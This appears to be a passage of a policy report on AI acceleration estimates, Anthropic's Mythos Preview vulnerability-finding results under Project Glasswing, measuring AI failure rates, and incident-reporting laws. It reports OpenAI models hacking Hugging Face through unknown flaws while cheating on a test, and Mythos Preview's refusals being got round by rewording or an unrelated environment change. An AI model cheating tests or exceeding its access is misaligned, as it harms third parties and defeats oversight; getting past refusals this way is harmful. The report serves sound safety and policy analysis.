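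METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

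Cotra reasons in the opposite direction from Kwa, starting with the doubled pace of progress and estimating how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, far above Kwa's 2.5. AI improved between the two estimates, but they also rest on different data and assumptions, so the gap doesn't measure a few months' progress.

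The starting figure is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If methods had improved only 1.4 times as fast, Cotra's squaring step would imply that labour was about twice as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it remained very unsure.

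The cause of the faster progress matters as much as its size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that larger training runs do not explain it. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends more on chip supply, and forecasters should not assume that better models alone will keep increasing the pace.

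A sensible forecaster would therefore raise their estimate of the current pace more than their estimate of the pace two years from now, and keep a wide range around both. For a simpler question, such as how much a new model will help those who deploy it, they can calculate the adjustment.

Suppose a forecaster expects an average gain of 0.15 in log-odds, based on past releases, with a standard error of 0.10. The five companies' complete results give 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.11. If the forecaster weights each figure by 1 ÷ (standard error)², the new estimate is about 0.18. If the forecaster saw only the two published successes and took them at face value, the estimate would rise too far, to about 0.22. That change is more than twice as large, even though two results carry less weight than five.

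Private evidence can predict some things that benchmarks don't. A provider tests its models before release, so its internal results can reveal a change in the pace of progress before any public leaderboard does. A deployer's results show whether better benchmark scores carry over to its kind of work. Larkfield's third model, for example, passed 84% of tasks instead of the expected 90%. These results may also help predict demand, because companies are likely to give more work to a model that has just done well on their own tests.

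It is still unclear how much this would improve forecasts, but a pool could test it with little effort. Before each major release, forecasters would predict every member's result using only public scores. They would then see how each member's results had changed with previous versions and predict again. After a few releases, the pool could compare the errors in the two sets of predictions to see whether the private results were worth collecting.

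## What deployers' evidence adds to safety assessment

Deployers have given safety assessors fairly good evidence about one dangerous ability, hacking, but very little about how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Several early users published their results, which gave outsiders a chance to check Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous.

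Anthropic claimed that the model was much better both at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and at working out how to exploit them. An attacker has to do both, while a defender can fix a flaw that nobody has worked out how to exploit. Companies list many of the flaws they fix in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs.

### What the early users found

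The cleanest comparison was XBOW's, in which Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

Ziegler also reports less favourable results. XBOW asked the models whether scripts were safe to run on a client's live site. On borderline cases that staff had labelled by hand, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. Mythos Preview applied the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. Ziegler doesn't give the number of cases, and a gap this small could be due to chance unless there were several hundred. Mythos Preview was also expensive, and at equal running cost it was not the best model on XBOW's tests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, quotes XBOW's praise but leaves out its findings on judgment and cost.

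Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported a much larger change. It announced that work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview had led to 271 in Firefox 150 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Anthropic presents this as a more than tenfold increase.

Mozilla changed the harness as well as the model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent, Mozilla's engineers built their own system, which writes and runs a test to check each suspected flaw. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and later switched to Mythos Preview. Mozilla doesn't say how many flaws Opus 4.6 found with this system, so it's unclear how much of the increase came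 from the model. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It doesn't usually test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and an attacker can rarely take over the browser with only one serious flaw.

Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, used Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to Anthropic, this uncovered 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" in the same harness, but often stopped before proving that an attacker could use the bugs. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and check that it worked. This supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation more than its claim about discovery, although Cloudflare gives no counts for the other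 models.

The security company Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVEs covering 75 issues in May, when it usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month. But its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes these as the results of the first full scan of more than 130 products. Any good tool would probably have uncovered a backlog in such a scan. The company also used Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and didn't separate the models' results. The security blog flyingpenguin argues that Palo Alto's advisory feed contradicts the company's account in at least three ways.

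Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was unimpressed by Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) adds that other AI tools, including ZeroPath's, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities). Stenberg acknowledges that those tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other code.

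But curl still had flaws after the Mythos scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later community effort led to patches for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low. One had been in the code for 25 years, so Mythos Preview must have missed it.

### A 42% cut from what?

XBOW's result is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. Ziegler states the reduction but not the starting rate, which readers have to estimate from charts. Here are two possible starting points:

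| Flaws missed by the old model | Flaws missed after a 42% cut | Extra flaws found per 1,000 | Increase in flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.4% | 126 | 18% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 21 | 2% |

If Opus 4.6 missed 30% of the flaws, Mythos Preview would give attackers a substantial new advantage. If Opus 4.6 missed only 5%, a publicly available model could already find nearly all the flaws in the test, and restricting Mythos Preview would protect much less. A company defending its own software might still value even the smaller improvement, because an attacker could find any flaw the company misses.

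The missing baseline also makes the 42% and 55% figures hard to compare. If Opus 4.6 missed 30% of the flaws without the source code and 10% with it, Mythos Preview's 42% reduction would equal 12.6 percentage points, and its 55% reduction only 5.5.

### Did the model or the money find the flaws?

Epoch AI looked for a wider effect in public vulnerability records. It counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large companies and open-source projects, and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI (2026) later put the totals at about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the announcement was about 490.

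The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the increase, but the number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar.

If a model finds one serious flaw for every $5,000 spent, a company that spends $1 million will find 200. With $10 million, the same model could find up to 2,000, though probably fewer because the easiest flaws are found first. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme. Spending on searches therefore rose while the models were improving, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to the number of flaws found.

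Epoch AI also notes evidence, including the curl result, that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE showed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE gave the models only the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, as its cyber index also indicated, but that the gain in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. It thinks the practical benefits probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgments of how serious each flaw was.

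Some of the extra spending may be an effect of the better model, since a company might not pay for a large search until a model produced few enough false alarms to make its reports worth reading. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Palo Alto reported that about 30% of its findings were false. At that rate, staff would have to check about 107 reports to find 75 real issues. If 80% had been false, they would have had to check 375.

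The increase also depends on which organisations are included. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the complete record, shows that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs fell from 2,926 in March to 2,561 in April, then rose to 7,995 in November. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview before announcing it, which may have raised the March figure. The CVEs are also dated by publication, not discovery. By November, many people had access to other capable models.

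CVE counts also depend on how organisations report flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast that attributed the rise in CVEs partly to AI and partly to structural changes in reporting. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three CVEs in Firefox 150, so a CVE count can greatly understate the number of flaws a company fixed.

A fairer test would give the old and new models the same budget, harness and copy of the code, then count the confirmed flaws each found. Mozilla could run this test on Firefox 149, since it says swapping models in its system is trivial.

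### Seven months of results

Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 5,087, and they had fixed 629. By November, Anthropic and its critics were drawing opposite conclusions from the programme.

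In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list and called the result a "staggering failure". Those fixes cover about 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but most candidates were still waiting for review, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's 629 fixes are about 12% of the flaws it had reported, which is a fairer measure of how maintainers responded. Neither percentage measures how good the model is at finding flaws.

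The 94.2% figure also has a weakness, because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic says the number of patches measures impact more reliably, though patches take a long time.

In the latest results from curl, the success rate of Anthropic's scanner depends heavily on what counts as a success. Curl received 45 reports from the scanner. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 of the 34 reports analysed so far did not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that 41 of the 45 identified real problems, though mostly trivial ones. The scanner usually found a real problem in the code but often misclassified it as a security risk.

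Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reports that attackers exploited 1.3% of the flaws discovered with AI, the same rate as for other flaws. These figures are reassuring about the flaws that defenders found, but they can't show what would have happened if attackers had received the model first, which Anthropic tried to prevent by restricting access.

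The early users' reports are good evidence that Mythos Preview made it easier for skilled security teams to find and prove serious flaws. They don't show how much better it was than older models at the same cost, or how much it would help an unskilled attacker. The early users also didn't try to measure whether Anthropic's restrictions were worth the delay for everyone else.

### What companies can see after release

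Some of the companies that tested what the model could do also noticed how it behaved. Mythos Preview refused to look for vulnerabilities in one Cloudflare project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. It also found serious bugs in another codebase but refused to write a demonstration attack until someone reworded the request. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were too inconsistent to serve as a complete safeguard, which a tester who stopped after the first refusal might have missed.

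Cloudflare also let the model write patches, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. A pre-release test that checked only whether the bug was gone would have passed them. The companies that run the software are more likely to notice the new fault, because they have the surrounding systems and see how those systems behave after the patch.

The number of conversations examined also matters. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations, there is only about a 10% chance that the harm will occur at all in a pre-release test of 10,000 conversations. If no failures occur in the test, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 3,300 (the usual approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of trials).

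Larkfield, the invented support company, handles about 8,000 conversations every two weeks, so it would see roughly two such failures a year and might dismiss them as accidents. Across 500 companies of the same size, there would be about 1,000 a year, enough to study what they had in common.

Larkfield's records of reversed refunds and returning customers would also reveal failures that even a very large test before release would miss.

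### Why a count is not a rate

One reported incident is enough to show that a model can do something. In July, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, using at least three previously unknown flaws. But to judge how likely this is to happen again, or whether a newer model is safer, an assessor also needs to know how many times the models had the opportunity.

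Even the number of uses may not be enough, because people don't notice or report every failure. In this invented example, the new model is twice as safe, but customers use it more and companies have become better at spotting problems:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Actual failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share of failures that companies report | 10% | 30% |
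| Reported failures | 10 | 60 |
| Reported failures per 100,000 sessions | 1 | 1.5 |
| Actual failures per 100,000 sessions | 10 | 5 |

The reports alone would show a sixfold rise. Dividing by the number of sessions removes most of it, but the new model still looks worse. To correct the rest, companies could inspect a random sample of sessions, including ones nobody complained about, and estimate how many failures they normally miss.

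Failure rates also depend on the unit being counted. A chatbot may answer one question in a session, while a coding agent may run 200 commands. If the agent does something harmful once in 1,000 sessions, its failure rate is one in 1,000 per session but one in 200,000 per command. A customer deciding whether to start a session needs the per-session rate, while an engineer deciding which commands should require approval needs the per-command rate, preferably with separate figures for harmless commands and those that can delete files.

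### Who has to report, and to whom

The main laws on AI incidents put most of the responsibility on providers, although deployers are often the first to see the damage.

| Law | Who must report | Where the report goes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Such companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | State of New York | 72 hours |
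| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses (postponed) | The AI system's provider, with some duties for its deployers | National authorities | Usually 15 days at most |

California's deadline starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

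SB 53 covers only what it calls critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape oversight and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot that wrongly promised thousands of refunds would not come close to qualifying. Harm involving both a model and other software doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it, so an investigator may need the deployer's records to work out whether the model or the other software caused the harm.

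Larkfield could still report an incident voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the number of times people used the model, so the state can't calculate the rate of incidents per use.

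The public will see little of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics object to this secrecy and to the AI law not covering harms such as discrimination. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

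Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice helps them show that they comply. Under the code, a first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for some other serious harms. The code also commits providers to making it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report problems to them, but it doesn't require those companies to report anything.

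For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act does place duties on deployers. The system's provider must monitor its performance throughout its life. The deployer must also monitor how the system works and immediately report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider and then to the authorities. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

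The Act also defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system in their work. Larkfield sells its own chatbot, so it would be a provider under the Act, and the shops that use the chatbot would be deployers. Customer support is not normally a high-risk use, so neither Larkfield nor the shops would have to report the refund fault even after the postponed rules apply.

### Should deployers have to report?

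The best argument for a wider reporting duty is that a developer can report only what it knows. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but a developer may never discover harm that shows up only in a customer's records. Hospitals in the United States have a similar duty to tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death, because the manufacturer might not otherwise find out.

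A wider duty would also help investigators trace similar failures at several companies to one model, when each company might otherwise have blamed its own settings.

The main objection is that regulators could receive more reports than they can use. In Project Glasswing, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports, and Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain trivial. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's list, far more than the number of fixes. An AI regulator that required every deployer to report every failure could have the same trouble keeping up.

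Small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the cost of reporting incidents. They may not know whether the model, the harness or an employee caused a problem, and they might have to monitor their customers more closely to find incidents at all. If a report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, companies might stop looking for problems or withdraw from voluntary incident-sharing schemes.

These objections apply much more strongly to a duty to report everything than to a duty to report deaths, serious injuries and major disruption. Serious incidents should be rare enough for regulators to examine each one, and it is reasonable to expect a company that knows its AI product contributed to a death to spend a day writing a report. The law could let companies report before they know the cause, and protect them from punishment for reporting without excusing the conduct that led to the incident.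 A narrow duty would still miss Larkfield's refund fault, but a voluntary pool would suit that kind of failure better.

Regulators would also need the number of uses, which providers could supply fairly easily because they already count their customers' requests for billing. Deployers would have to report how many sessions those requests made up, since one customer's problem can involve dozens of requests.
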